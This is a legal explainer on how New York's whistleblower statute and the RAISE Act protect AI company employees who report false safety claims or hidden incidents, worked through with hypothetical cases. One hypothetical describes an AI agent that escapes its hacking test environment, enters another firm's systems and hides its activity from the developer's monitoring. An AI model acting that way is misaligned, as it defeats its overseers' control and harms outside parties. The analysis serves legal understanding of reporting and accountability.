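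More commonly, the worker complains about the wrong kind of rule. In Goetz, the court held that neither company policies nor public health guidelines are a "law, rule or regulation". BlackRock tried to use this holding against Azhar, saying he had mentioned nothing but one of the company's core principles. An AI researcher who writes "this breaks our safety policy" could face the same argument. The researcher could avoid it by writing that the published report is false, or that the company has not followed the framework the law requires it to follow.

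### Which concerns match a RAISE Act duty

The RAISE Act requires large developers to follow their frontier AI frameworks, so these frameworks are an exception to the rule about company policies. Breaking an unpublished internal checklist, however, usually violates no law. The table below matches common concerns to duties in the bill text published by the New York State Senate.

| Concern | Duty | Developers it binds | Likely dispute |
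|---|---|---|---|
| False account of catastrophic risk or its management | No materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | Whether the statement was material, and whether the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |
| False claim to have followed the framework | No materially false or misleading statements | Large developers | The same |
| Skipped safety step | Comply with the framework | Large developers | Whether the framework promises the step |
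| Missing or incomplete transparency report | Publish it by the time of deployment | All for basic facts, large developers for risk assessments | Whether the developer deployed the model or substantially modified it |
| Unreported incident | Report it within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Whether the event meets one of four definitions |
| Missing summary of risks from internal use | Send it to the DFS office on schedule | Large developers | Whether there was an assessment to summarize |

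Some of these duties are narrower than they look. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to third parties, and the Act does not count access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, or send it to outside testers, without having to publish a transparency report. The developer must also send the DFS office a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. If it made no assessment, an employee has little to report under this clause alone, although the developer may have promised an assessment in its framework.

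The exception to the ban on false statements requires both good faith and reasonableness, so an honest but careless mistake can still violate the Act. The exception makes violations harder for employees to recognize, because they often know that a statement is false without knowing what its author thought. But Section 740 requires only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, and an employee who has seen contrary test results has a basis for suspecting more than an innocent mistake. An employee who knows that the author relied on a faulty spreadsheet has less reason to allege a violation.

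Once an employee has shown the company that a passage is wrong, the company can hardly claim good faith if it repeats the passage in its next report. It is less clear whether the company violates the Act by leaving the original passage online, because the good-faith exception applies to how the company "made" the statement, which may refer only to the day it was published.

The Act bars every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk and requires each one to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. This should not matter under Section 740, because the employee needs a reasonable belief that conduct is "in violation of law", and the definition of law does not require that a violation carry a fine. An employer could argue that a rule without a penalty is a guideline, but the Act words its rule on false statements as a prohibition.

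Guidance can also acquire legal force. The DFS office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as New York's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document must declare that it is doing so, and failing to meet the document's standards then violates the RAISE Act. An employee could then rely on a document that would otherwise count as a guideline rather than law under Goetz.

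### Conduct before January 1, 2027

Section 740 requires the employee to believe that the conduct violates a statute, and conduct in 2026 cannot violate the RAISE Act because the Act's duties begin in 2027. An employee could argue that the Act is already a "duly enacted" statute under Section 740 because the legislature enacted it well before 2027, but the employee would still have to believe that the conduct violates it. Cueto lost because she relied on orders that had expired, and a judge could treat a statute that is not yet in force the same way.

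Waiting until January to report does not turn earlier conduct into a violation. The employee's position is better if the conduct continues. For example, a company that repeats a false claim from a 2026 system card in a 2027 transparency report makes a new statement under the Act.

For conduct in 2026, California's SB 53 fits best, because it already imposes similar duties on frontier developers. It is unclear, however, whether SB 53 counts as "law" under Section 740. The definition includes "any duly enacted federal, state or local statute" and does not limit this to New York statutes. The legislature also included "any state legislature" in its list of public bodies, which suggests that it knew how to refer to states in general. An employer would answer that New York lawmakers normally legislate about New York law, and that courts should read Section 740 narrowly. A decision under the old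 text, available on the New York Courts website, quotes an appellate ruling that the provisions on retaliatory discharge "are to be strictly construed".

The employee has the better argument on the wording, since "any" is hard to limit to one state's laws. No court appears to have decided whether other states' laws count. If a court held that only New York statutes do, the employee's reasonable belief that SB 53 qualifies might not protect them. Goetz asked whether Cueto's belief about the emergency orders was reasonable, but he decided for himself whether health guidelines were "law".

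Section 349 of the General Business Law, New York's consumer protection law, forbids deceptive business practices. Courts apply it to conduct that is aimed at consumers and materially misleading. A public claim that a chatbot passed safety tests it never took could qualify, at least if the company used the claim to attract customers in New York. A false passage in a technical appendix is a harder case, because few consumers read it. A confidential misstatement to a regulator would fall outside Section 349. The Federal Trade Commission Act similarly bans deceptive practices, and Section 740 expressly includes federal statutes.

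An employee who reports a false safety claim from 2026 could therefore rely on SB 53, Section 349 and the federal ban at the same time. The danger ground is also available, regardless of when the RAISE Act takes effect.

### When a danger is substantial and specific

Section 740 does not define "substantial and specific danger." Most decisions on the phrase come from before 2022, when workers had to show both a violation and a danger. These older cases still matter because the court in *Cueto* found no sign that the legislature wanted to expand the meaning of a threat to public health and safety when it changed the rest of the provision.

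Concerns about purely financial wrongdoing do not qualify. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals rejected the claim of a worker who had objected to alleged fraudulent billing of New York City, because nobody's health or safety was at risk. A report that a lab misled investors about a model's safety would probably not qualify either.

The number of people who must be in danger is less settled. *Villarin v Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012) concerned a school nurse who saw a student with an injured cheek. His father admitted hitting him. The headmaster allegedly discouraged the nurse from reporting this to the state's child abuse register, though the law required her to. She reported it and lost her job. The school argued that one child was not the public. Renwick, writing for a majority of three judges, replied that the statute does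 not require a large-scale threat and that a danger to any member of the public may be enough, provided the claim rests on more than "mere speculation".

Renwick gave weight to the risk that the harm would recur. She relied on *Rodgers*, where paramedics had made mistakes before a patient's death and the hospital had not shown that it disciplined or retrained them. She also cited a case about a burn-unit doctor, where it was enough that his behavior might injure a patient. By the same logic, the school's alleged refusal to report abuse could expose other children to harm.

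Two judges dissented. Justice DeGrasse argued that "public" refers to an entire community and that a single suspected case of abuse did not prove a schoolwide practice. He pointed to *Kern v. DePaul Mental Health Services* (1989), where the neglect of one patient was not enough. Later decisions have not fully settled the matter. Goetz cited a 2023 federal ruling according to which courts have generally applied the requirement to dangers to the public at large.

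Whether a danger of infection is too speculative can depend on the circumstances. In *Lawlor v. Wymbs, Inc* (2023), decided by the Appellate Division, First Department, an employee had complained in June 2020 that his employer let a visitor enter the workplace without a mask or social distancing. The ruling mentions no actual infection, but the judges considered it "hardly" speculative that indoor contact before vaccines existed would expose staff and their families to a deadly virus. Goetz distinguished Cueto's complaint because it came in 2024, and held that the danger from her coughing manager was too speculative.

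Goetz evaluated the danger itself, although the amended text requires only a reasonable belief in it. Merle followed the text more closely, holding that the veterinarian had adequately alleged a reasonable belief that the clinic's handling of fentanyl endangered the public. She relied on the drug's potential for addiction and overdose and on several examples that suggested a recurring practice. But she warned that the veterinarian might later have to connect the poor records and unlicensed staff more clearly to a public threat.

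### Low-probability catastrophes

AI safety researchers often fear a different kind of harm from the harm in these cases. It could kill far more people than a careless clinic could, but they may think it unlikely in any given year. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as a certainty of killing ten. No decision discussed here uses this kind of calculation, and it is an open question whether a court would accept it as proof of a substantial danger.

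The history of Section 740 gives some support to researchers who warn of improbable disasters. DeGrasse's dissent in *Villarin* quotes an earlier opinion, *Leibowitz v. Bank Leumi*, on the statute's purpose. *Leibowitz* describes the typical whistleblower as someone who works at a hazardous installation, notices a dangerous condition and gets fired for telling the authorities. It expresses the hope that such reports would make disasters like the Bhopal chemical leak, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger less frequent. Each of these was improbable on any given day, so Section 740 would do little to prevent such disasters if it protected only people who warn of likely ones.

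Researchers can also cite the legislature's findings in the RAISE Act. The bill text published by the New York State Senate refers to concern that advanced AI's capabilities could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop it with diligence and reasonable precaution, which makes it difficult to dismiss the subject as fantasy. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so an employee whose evidence meets that definition has a good argument that the danger is substantial.

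Employers can respond that the danger must also be specific. At Bhopal or Three Mile Island, a worker could have pointed to a particular valve or tank. The burn unit had a particular doctor, and the early pandemic had a known virus with a known route of infection. A claim that a model could help terrorists build a weapon depends on more steps. Someone has to want the weapon, get past the model's safeguards, receive instructions better than those already available, and carry them out in a laboratory. If the employee has evidence for only one of these steps, a judge may find the rest speculative. The legislative findings address the risks of AI systems in general, not those of any particular model.

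Employers could also rely on *Cotrone v Consolidated Edison Co. of N.Y., Inc.* (2008), in which the Appellate Division, First Department, upheld a verdict for the electricity company Con Edison after a nonjury trial. Later courts quote the decision as saying that Section 740 requires "a certain quantum of dangerous activity". An employer could argue that a very unlikely harm falls short of this quantum, however severe it would be.

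The outcome will probably depend on how concrete the evidence is. Suppose testers repeatedly obtained working instructions for enhancing a pathogen from the public version of a model, and the company knew and left the model online. A report of these facts would identify a defect, a mechanism and a continuing practice, and a court could hardly call it speculation even if an attack remained unlikely. A researcher is much less likely to qualify if they believe, based on general arguments, that the next generation of models has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control. The 2022 standard helps employees who are uncertain about the facts, but the danger they report must still be "specific".

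### Five reports about AI safety

The evaluation researcher in Manhattan has a strong case on the illegality ground. The test records contradict the transparency report, and an error about biological weapons is probably material. If the researcher knows of a careful comparison showing that the two versions of the model behave alike, there is less reason to believe a violation occurred.

The danger ground adds little, because a model can be harmless even if the company skipped a test. It would help more if the earlier version had almost reached the company's threshold for dangerous capabilities and later training had improved the model's knowledge of biology. The researcher would then have a specific reason, beyond the skipped test, to think that the released model was dangerous.

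A second employee learns that the company skipped an outside firm's test to launch on time. Whether this is illegal depends on where the company promised the test. If a large frontier developer's framework states that an outside firm will test every new model before launch, skipping the test violates the Act. If the framework states that the company will use outside testers "where appropriate", the employee needs some reason to think that the company's own criteria called for an outside test. A promise in a blog post is not part of the framework, though it could be misleading if the company never intended to keep it.

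The company might reply that it had changed the framework before launch. The RAISE Act allows 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so an employee who checks the website on launch day may see an outdated version. The employee's belief would then be mistaken but still reasonable. To argue that the model posed a danger, the employee could compare the company to the hospital in *Rodgers*, which had not shown that it corrected its paramedics' mistakes. But those paramedics had already treated a patient badly, whereas an untested model may have no defect. Without evidence of a defect, this employee would probably win only on the illegality ground.

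A third report concerns an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. During a test of its hacking skills, the agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's systems without injuring anyone.

If a developer kept such an event secret in 2027, an employee would first have to show that the Act required a report. Because the agent injured nobody, the most promising of the four definitions covers deceptive techniques against the developer. An agent that hid its activity from the developer's monitoring might meet that definition. The developer could answer that the agent evaded a barrier without deceiving anyone, or that the event did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

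The developer might also rely on the exception for evaluations, but this applies only to tests designed to produce the deceptive behavior. A test of hacking skills inside a closed environment is not obviously designed to make agents deceive their developer. Since a reasonable person could read the definition either way, an employee who knew that the agent had hidden its activity would probably qualify on the illegality ground. An employee who knew only that the agent had crossed a network boundary would have a weaker case, unless the company had broken a promise in its framework about containing agents or responding to incidents.

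The employee would also have to present this as the employer's conduct, such as its failure to report the attack or its decision to keep running the test without better isolation. Whether the report would qualify under Section 740's danger ground is uncertain, because that ground requires a danger to health or safety, and an intrusion into a software company harms its business and perhaps its customers' privacy. Evidence that the same agent could reach a hospital or power grid, and that the employer had not fixed the fault, would bring the report closer to *Rodgers*.

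If the intrusion happened before January 1, 2027, the employee could not rely on the RAISE Act. The employee could rely on California's SB 53 if Section 740 covers the laws of other states. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to computers without authorization, but intent would be hard to prove against a company whose agent escaped by accident. It would be easier to prove if staff knowingly let an attack continue.

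Employees are in the weakest position when their lab fully follows its own framework but they consider the framework too lenient. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles ten subjects, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for most of them. A company may choose a high threshold for dangerous capabilities as long as it publishes and applies that threshold. An employee could report a framework that omits one of the ten subjects or describes it in a single vague sentence. But setting the threshold higher than an employee thinks it should be is not a violation, just as Cueto could not rely on the argument that keeping sick colleagues at home was sensible.

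This employee therefore has to rely on the danger ground. The reasonable-belief threshold is lenient, but the belief must concern something the model can do. Test results showing that the public model gives novices expert-level help with a weapon might be enough, even though the company's rules permit the release. An internal memo arguing that the industry is moving too fast would not be enough, because Section 740 protects a policy disagreement, however well informed, only if the employee reasonably believes there is a violation or a substantial and specific danger.

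The last report comes from an employee of a start-up with $200 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The start-up claims on its website that its safeguards block all requests for help with chemical weapons, but the employee has seen tests in which the safeguards often failed. The company is a frontier developer, so the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to it. The employee would qualify for protection on the illegality ground, although the Attorney General could not seek a RAISE Act penalty from a company of this size.

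The start-up has no legal duty to publish a framework or follow one. If it has a voluntary framework and falsely claims to have complied with it, it does not violate the specific ban on such claims, which covers only large developers. The employee would have to argue that the claim also misrepresents how the company manages catastrophic risk, which will often be true. Failed safeguards on a public model could also support the danger ground if the tests show the model giving useful help. The Act does not cover a company below the computing threshold at all, so its employees would have to rely on consumer protection law or on the danger itself.

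## Reporting to the employer first and then to the Attorney General

Before disclosing a qualifying concern to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. A worker who goes to the public body without doing both loses the protection of Section 740, unless one of five exceptions applies.

On Monday, March 1, 2027, the evaluation researcher in Manhattan writes to her manager that the transparency report describes tests of the released model, although the company tested only an earlier version. On March 12, the manager replies that the report will not be changed, without giving a reason. On March 22, she files a complaint with the Attorney General. She has probably satisfied the notice rule, but courts have barely interpreted it, and some of her colleagues would face harder questions about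 whom to tell and how long to wait.

### Which acts require notice

Subdivision 2 of Section 740, as published by the New York State Senate, protects three kinds of act. Paragraph (a) covers disclosing, or threatening to disclose, the employer's conduct to a supervisor or a public body. Paragraph (b) covers giving information to, or testifying before, a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry into the conduct. Paragraph (c) covers objecting to the conduct or refusing to take part in it. The notice rule, in subdivision 3, applies only to disclosures to a public body under paragraph (a).

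Section 740 therefore protects the researcher from the moment she sends her March 1 message. If the company fires her for it on March 5, she can sue without having contacted an authority. The law would also protect her if she had threatened in the message to go to the Attorney General unless the company corrected the report, because paragraph (a) covers threats and subdivision 3 restricts only an employee who "makes such disclosure".

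Under paragraph (b), an employee can answer an investigator's questions without first telling a manager if the Attorney General is already investigating the developer. The Attorney General's September 2026 alert inviting AI workers to report concerns probably does not have the same effect. Paragraph (b) requires an inquiry into the worker's own employer, and the alert did not identify a specific company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1. Workers usually cannot find out whether a confidential investigation has begun, so relying on paragraph (b) for an unsolicited tip is risky. If the tip leads the Attorney General's office to open an inquiry and send the worker questions, the answers should fall under paragraph (b).

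A researcher who refuses to sign off on a summary of tests that never took place can rely on paragraph (c). She could also argue that a critical social media post counts as objecting. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the list of permitted recipients in paragraph (a) with very little effect.

### Who counts as a supervisor

Section 740 defines a supervisor as someone within the employer's organization who has either authority to direct and control the worker's performance or managerial authority to correct the violation. The researcher's manager meets the first test, even with no authority over the transparency report. A head of policy who could correct the report meets the second, even if the researcher has never worked for that person. A senior scientist with neither kind of authority is not a supervisor, even if they are influential.

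The second test refers only to violations of law, so the company's safety chief might not count as a "supervisor" when an employee reports a lawful release they consider dangerous. The employee can avoid this problem by also telling their line manager. A bill from April 2025, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), would extend the second test to anyone with authority to correct "illegal or dangerous business activity" but would keep the duty to notify the employer first.

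Section 740 does not mention hotlines or internal safety channels. A message to such a channel should be enough if it reaches a compliance manager who can act on it. It is less clear whether a hotline run by an outside vendor qualifies, because the vendor's staff are not part of the employer. The statute requires only a good-faith effort, though, so an employee who followed the company's published procedure has a good argument even if the message never reached the right person. A post in a large group chat is weaker evidence of such an effort. An employee who reports anonymously may later have to prove that they sent the message.

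The employee must bring to the supervisor's attention the same "activity, policy or practice" that she later reports to the Attorney General. If the researcher had told her manager only that testing felt rushed, the developer could argue that it never had a chance to correct a false report.

Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* advises AI companies to audit their internal channels so that employees have a meaningful way to raise concerns before going outside the company. A working channel also helps the company, because it can fix a mistake before anyone reports it to the state, and an employee who ignored the channel will find it harder to claim a good-faith effort to notify the employer.

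### How long the employer has to respond

Section 740 does not specify how many days a "reasonable opportunity to correct" lasts. The best guidance comes from *John Tipaldo v. Christopher Lynn*, a 2015 decision by New York's highest court about a public employee. Judge Abdus-Salaam wrote that Tipaldo, an official in New York City's transportation department, discovered that the department had bought "don't honk" signs from an acquaintance of its commissioner for $6,000. Tipaldo alleged that the commissioner and a deputy had broken the city's bidding rules and then backdated a memorandum to cover this up. He told his immediate supervisors and went to the department's Inspector General one or two business days later, and the department then demoted him.

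At the time, the law required public employees to make a good-faith effort to inform the "appointing authority" and to give it a reasonable time to act. Tipaldo's appointing authority was the two men he was accusing. The court held that he had done enough by telling his immediate supervisors, and that judges should consider an employee's conduct as a whole.

The decision helps AI workers, but treating two days as the standard would be a mistake. Tipaldo's superiors already knew that staff had questioned the purchase, and city rules required him to report misconduct to the Inspector General without delay. Few AI companies are likely to require employees to report them to the state. An employer could also point out that lawmakers repealed the notice rule for public employees in 2015, according to a later New York State court decision, but kept a version of it in Section 740 when they rewrote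 that statute in 2021. That suggests they wanted private employers to have a real chance to respond.

How much time is reasonable will probably depend on the correction. A developer can change a sentence on its website in a day, but repeating a biological evaluation may take weeks. The researcher waited 21 days after her message and 10 days after her manager refused to change the report. After that refusal, she had little reason to wait longer. Filing on March 22 would have been riskier if the manager had told her the company was repeating the tests and would publish a correction by April 15.

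For an unreported critical safety incident, the RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting deadline provides a more natural time limit. An employee's message to a manager may start the 72 hours, because it can give the developer reason to believe that an incident occurred. An employee who then contacts the state the next morning has given the company less time than the Act allows. After three days the employee's position is much stronger, but the employee may need to ask whether the company has filed a report, since incident reports are confidential.

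### The five exceptions

Many safety concerns at AI labs involve a distant danger and a manager who might fix the problem if someone explained it. No exception to the notice requirement covers that situation. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote that several exceptions "render the notice requirement superfluous", which is too strong, at least for AI workers.

An employee does not have to notify the employer first if there is "an imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety". Fisher Phillips paraphrases this as "imminent or serious", but the statute requires both. This exception is the only one that does not mention a reasonable belief or expectation, so a court could require proof that the danger existed. An employee who relied on the exception would then be in much the same position as the physicist in *Bordell*.

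Imminence is the main obstacle for AI workers. A public model that gives out working instructions for making a pathogen is a serious danger, but it may not be an imminent one if nobody is trying to make the pathogen. In *McCormick v. NYU Langone Med. Ctr* (2019), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, generously interpreted similar wording in Section 741, the separate law for health care workers. Victoria McCormick, a respiratory therapist, saw a supervisor use a contaminated part on a newborn's breathing equipment and reported it to the state the next morning. It was the third incident in ten days. The judge reasoned that even if that baby was out of danger, the supervisor was still an imminent threat to future patients.

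An employee could argue that a dangerous public model similarly threatens whoever its next malicious user might target, but McCormick's supervisor treated patients daily and had already made three mistakes, whereas a pathogen attack may never happen. The argument is weaker still for a model due for release in three months, because the employee has time to tell a manager. The exception fits best when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, such as when an AI agent is interfering with a hospital's systems. The developer must then alert an authority within 24 hours, so a court could hardly blame an employee for alerting one immediately.

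The exception for concealment applies if the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment. The researcher could use it if her manager had written the false passage and had already told testers to delete old results from a shared folder. General distrust of management would probably not be enough. A policy of deleting all chat messages after 30 days would probably not be enough either, because the messages would be deleted whether or not she reported. The policy would, however, be a reason to give the company less time. It is unclear whether an employee who distrusts one supervisor must try another. The statute refers to reporting to "the supervisor", which favors the employee, but Tipaldo had told someone, which was an advantage.

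Employees also do not need to give notice if the conduct could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor. The danger need not be imminent, so an employee who finds that a chatbot encourages young users to hurt themselves could go straight to the Attorney General. New York will ban unsafe chatbot features for children from June 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), so such a report may also allege a violation of law. The researcher could argue that a biological attack would harm children too, but the exception would then cover almost any danger to the public.

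The exception for physical harm will rarely matter at an AI company. The employee must reasonably believe that reporting to the supervisor would result in physical harm to the employee or someone else, and losing a job or unvested stock is not physical harm. An employee might use the exception after discovering that a supervisor was helping a violent criminal group steal model weights.

The most useful exception for AI workers is probably the one that applies when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows about the conduct and will not correct it. A manager who attended the meeting where the team decided to reuse the old results knew about the conduct, but one who only approved the transparency report may not have known that the company tested the wrong version.

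Courts have excused health care workers from giving notice on similar facts. In *Skelly v New York City Health & Hosps. Corp* (2018), the physician Michael Skelly alleged that his hospital told him to stop testing the home drinking water of patients with Legionnaires' disease, and not to associate himself with the hospital if he insisted on continuing. The Appellate Division, First Department, held that a formal objection would have been futile and that his supervisors knew his view because he kept testing. An AI evaluator whose manager orders her to stop a series of tests could make the same argument. In McCormick's case, co-workers had already complained about the earlier incidents and she had seen no corrective action. The appeals court agreed in 2020 that she had reason to expect no corrective action.

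The notice rule for health care workers does not mention a good-faith effort, so it is stricter on its face than Section 740's. If courts were flexible about that rule, they should be at least as flexible about Section 740's. Even if a court thought three weeks was too short, the researcher could cite her manager's reply of March 12 to argue that the manager knew about the false passage and had refused to correct it.

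The notice rule has no exception for employees who have never heard of it. An unsuccessful bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2021), would have excused them if their employer had not posted the required notice of their rights. Current law requires employers to post this notice but does not excuse employees from the rule if an employer fails to do so.

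### If the researcher skips her manager

Suppose the researcher files with the Attorney General on March 1 without first reporting her concern to the company. The company finds out and dismisses her on April 5 because of the filing. She has probably lost her claim under Section 740, even if the passage was false and the Attorney General later obtains a penalty for it.

None of the exceptions applies in this version. She knows that the released model went untested, but has no evidence that it is dangerous. The test records are not at risk of being destroyed, and her manager did not know about the mismatch and might have corrected it. The company could even use as its defense that it fired her for going to the government, because a disclosure without the required notice is not an exercise of rights under Section 740.

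Telling her manager on March 2 would not protect the first filing, because the notice has to come before the disclosure. It would protect her for the internal complaint, and for a second filing if the company then refused to act. But she would have to persuade a jury that the company dismissed her for those later acts and not for what she did on March 1.

### Who can receive the report

The definition of public body is broad, but not every public body is equally useful to the researcher:

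| Recipient | Public body under Section 740? | Use for a false transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Yes | Can sue a large developer over it |
| DFS office | Yes | Limited, since its public form is for critical safety incidents |
| Legislators and their staff | Yes | Can ask questions and hold hearings |
| Federal agencies | Yes | Depends on whether federal law also applies |
| Foreign regulators | Probably not | May have their own rules |
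| Journalists, non-profit groups, social media | No | Can publicize it |

The RAISE Act bill text from the New York State Senate requires a report of a critical safety incident to the DFS office to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public. It must also consider passing reports to the Attorney General. An employee who knows of a hidden incident could therefore send the information to both the DFS office and the Attorney General rather than rely on a referral.

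Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news article, abbreviates the new office's name as DIGIT and reports that New York has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act. The office's first employee is Mark Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer of a compliance software company.

The definition of "public body" includes individual members and employees of Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, so a state senator's aide counts as one. This protects employees who prefer to talk to a legislator, but even an informal conversation with an aide can be a disclosure that requires notice to the employer. The researcher could lose protection for that conversation if she had it in February, before telling her manager.

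Every government body in the definition of "public body" is federal, state or local, so it probably doesn't cover British or EU regulators. An employee might argue that the list isn't exhaustive because the definition uses the word "includes", but it would be hard to extend a list of official bodies to newspapers or campaign groups.

Going to the press does not cancel the protection for an earlier report, but it gives the employer another explanation for a dismissal. If the researcher files on March 22 and gives an interview on March 23, the company can say it fired her for the interview. She would have to show that her complaint to the manager or the Attorney General was the reason.

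### How the portal works

The New York Attorney General's whistleblower portal has existed since October 2019 and takes complaints about any industry, although Our Town Downtown, a Manhattan newspaper, reported in September 2026 that Attorney General Letitia James had opened a whistleblower website for AI. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, users at the portal's launch had to download Tor, software that conceals who is visiting a website. After filing, they received a unique code that let them exchange messages with the office about the complaint without revealing their names. Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places* adds that users filled out a form describing the misconduct and could upload files. Some of these steps may have changed since 2019.

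The researcher's complaint would probably reach the ASSET Unit, which James created in November 2026 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The complaint should identify the passage, the version the company tested and the version it released. It should also mention the March 1 message and the March 12 reply, which would later help prove that she notified the company first. Her confidentiality obligations partly determine whether she may attach the test records.

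### Named and anonymous reports

The portal accepts anonymous complaints, and the Attorney General's office also offers to treat complaints confidentially. Someone who files confidentially gives investigators a name but asks them not to share it with the company. Having a name makes it easier for investigators to ask follow-up questions or arrange testimony. Someone who files anonymously can still answer questions through the portal if it still works as it did in 2019, but investigators may find it harder to judge whether the person was in a position to know about the reported problem.

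Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, because an employer that cannot identify the reporter cannot punish them, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove. Section 740 forbids adverse action taken "because" of a protected act, so an employee has to show that the employer knew or at least suspected who made the report.

McCormick faced this problem after her complaint to the state health department. The hospital argued that there was no evidence it knew of the complaint when it fired her. The appeals court let her case continue, partly because the manager who decided to fire her had not given a sworn statement that he was unaware of the complaint, according to FindLaw's *Victoria McCormick v. NYU Langone Medical Center*. She also had evidence from the hospital's own hotline, where an anonymous caller said on May 30, 2015, that she was a whistleblower and would lose her job for it. Her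 dismissal letter was dated June 1. Most employees will not have evidence like that call, and a careful employer will provide the sworn statement.

The notice rule makes an anonymous filing less likely to hide the researcher's identity, but it also makes anonymity less of an obstacle to a retaliation claim. When the Attorney General asks the developer about the same passage she complained about three weeks earlier, her manager will probably guess who filed. Anonymity may hide very little if few others knew about the old test results. But her March 1 message is itself a protected act, and the company cannot deny knowing about it. If the company fires her in April, she can sue over the internal complaint even if she cannot prove the company knew about the filing.

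Anonymity is more useful to an employee who relied on the concealment exception and told nobody at work. That employee also risks more if the company finds out, because they have no internal complaint to rely on. The company might guess wrong and dismiss someone who never reported anything. Section 740 protects an employee who "does" one of the listed acts, so the wrongly suspected employee may have no claim.

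## Confidentiality agreements and company documents

The evaluation researcher in Manhattan almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined the developer, and the test log that would support her complaint belongs to the company. Section 740 prohibits the company from punishing her for disclosing its conduct to the Attorney General. But the text published by the New York State Senate does not mention confidentiality agreements, trade secrets or copied files. The company might therefore be unable to punish her for the complaint but still be free to dismiss or sue her over a file she attached to it.

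### Contracts that would forbid a report

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing company information. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. Read literally, either agreement could prohibit a complaint to the Attorney General.

Some statutes void confidentiality terms that restrict disclosures. In Britain, Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a worker's agreement that would stop a protected disclosure, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. California's SB 53 prohibits restrictive confidentiality terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. New York's General Obligations Law voids contract terms that stop employees from disclosing facts about future discrimination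 claims, unless the contract says that employees may still speak to law enforcement and certain agencies. An employer could argue that New York's lawmakers know how to void a confidentiality term and chose not to do so in Section 740.

The researcher has a good answer in Section 740's definition of retaliatory action, which includes any attempt to "penalize" a current or former employee for exercising rights under the statute. A lawsuit for damages over a protected report would arguably be such an attempt. She could also rely on the general rule that courts do not enforce contract terms that violate public policy. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court stopped a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The court thought the agency's need for information outweighed the company's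 interest in the settlements. A New York judge would have to extend this reasoning to a state official and a different statute, but the argument for doing so is strong. This argument would not help an employee who went to a newspaper, since Section 740 does not protect disclosures to the press.

A contract clause can deter employees from speaking out even if no court would enforce it. In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London found that their contracts forbade them to criticize Google for the rest of their lives. One employee suspected that the clause was unenforceable and concluded that it must be meant to intimidate people, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. On October 30, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also removed the post-employment restriction for new hires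 but did not change existing contracts, IBTimes UK reports.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit terms, departing employees could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as pay for past work, unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI was a private company and employees could not freely sell their shares, so the threat could remain effective long after they left.

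The terms attracted public attention that month. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports people inside AI companies. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

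A second dispute concerned reports to the government. In a July 1, 2024, letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), anonymous OpenAI employees alleged that the company's agreements discouraged them from reporting securities violations. Nicodemus's *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* said that the agreements allegedly made them give up financial rewards for whistleblowing and tell the company about any contact with regulators. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the employees' lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, said that the contracts also blocked reports about AI safety.

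In the letter, OpenAI whistleblowers urged the SEC to approve an investigation immediately (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained a copy and wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 1 that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). According to AIWI, the SEC has not said publicly whether it took any action, so the claim that the agreements were illegal remains an allegation.

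The complaint had a firm legal basis if the employees described the contracts correctly. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule does not cover telling New York's Attorney General about a false transparency report. The Manhattan researcher could use it only if she also told the SEC about a possible securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about its testing.

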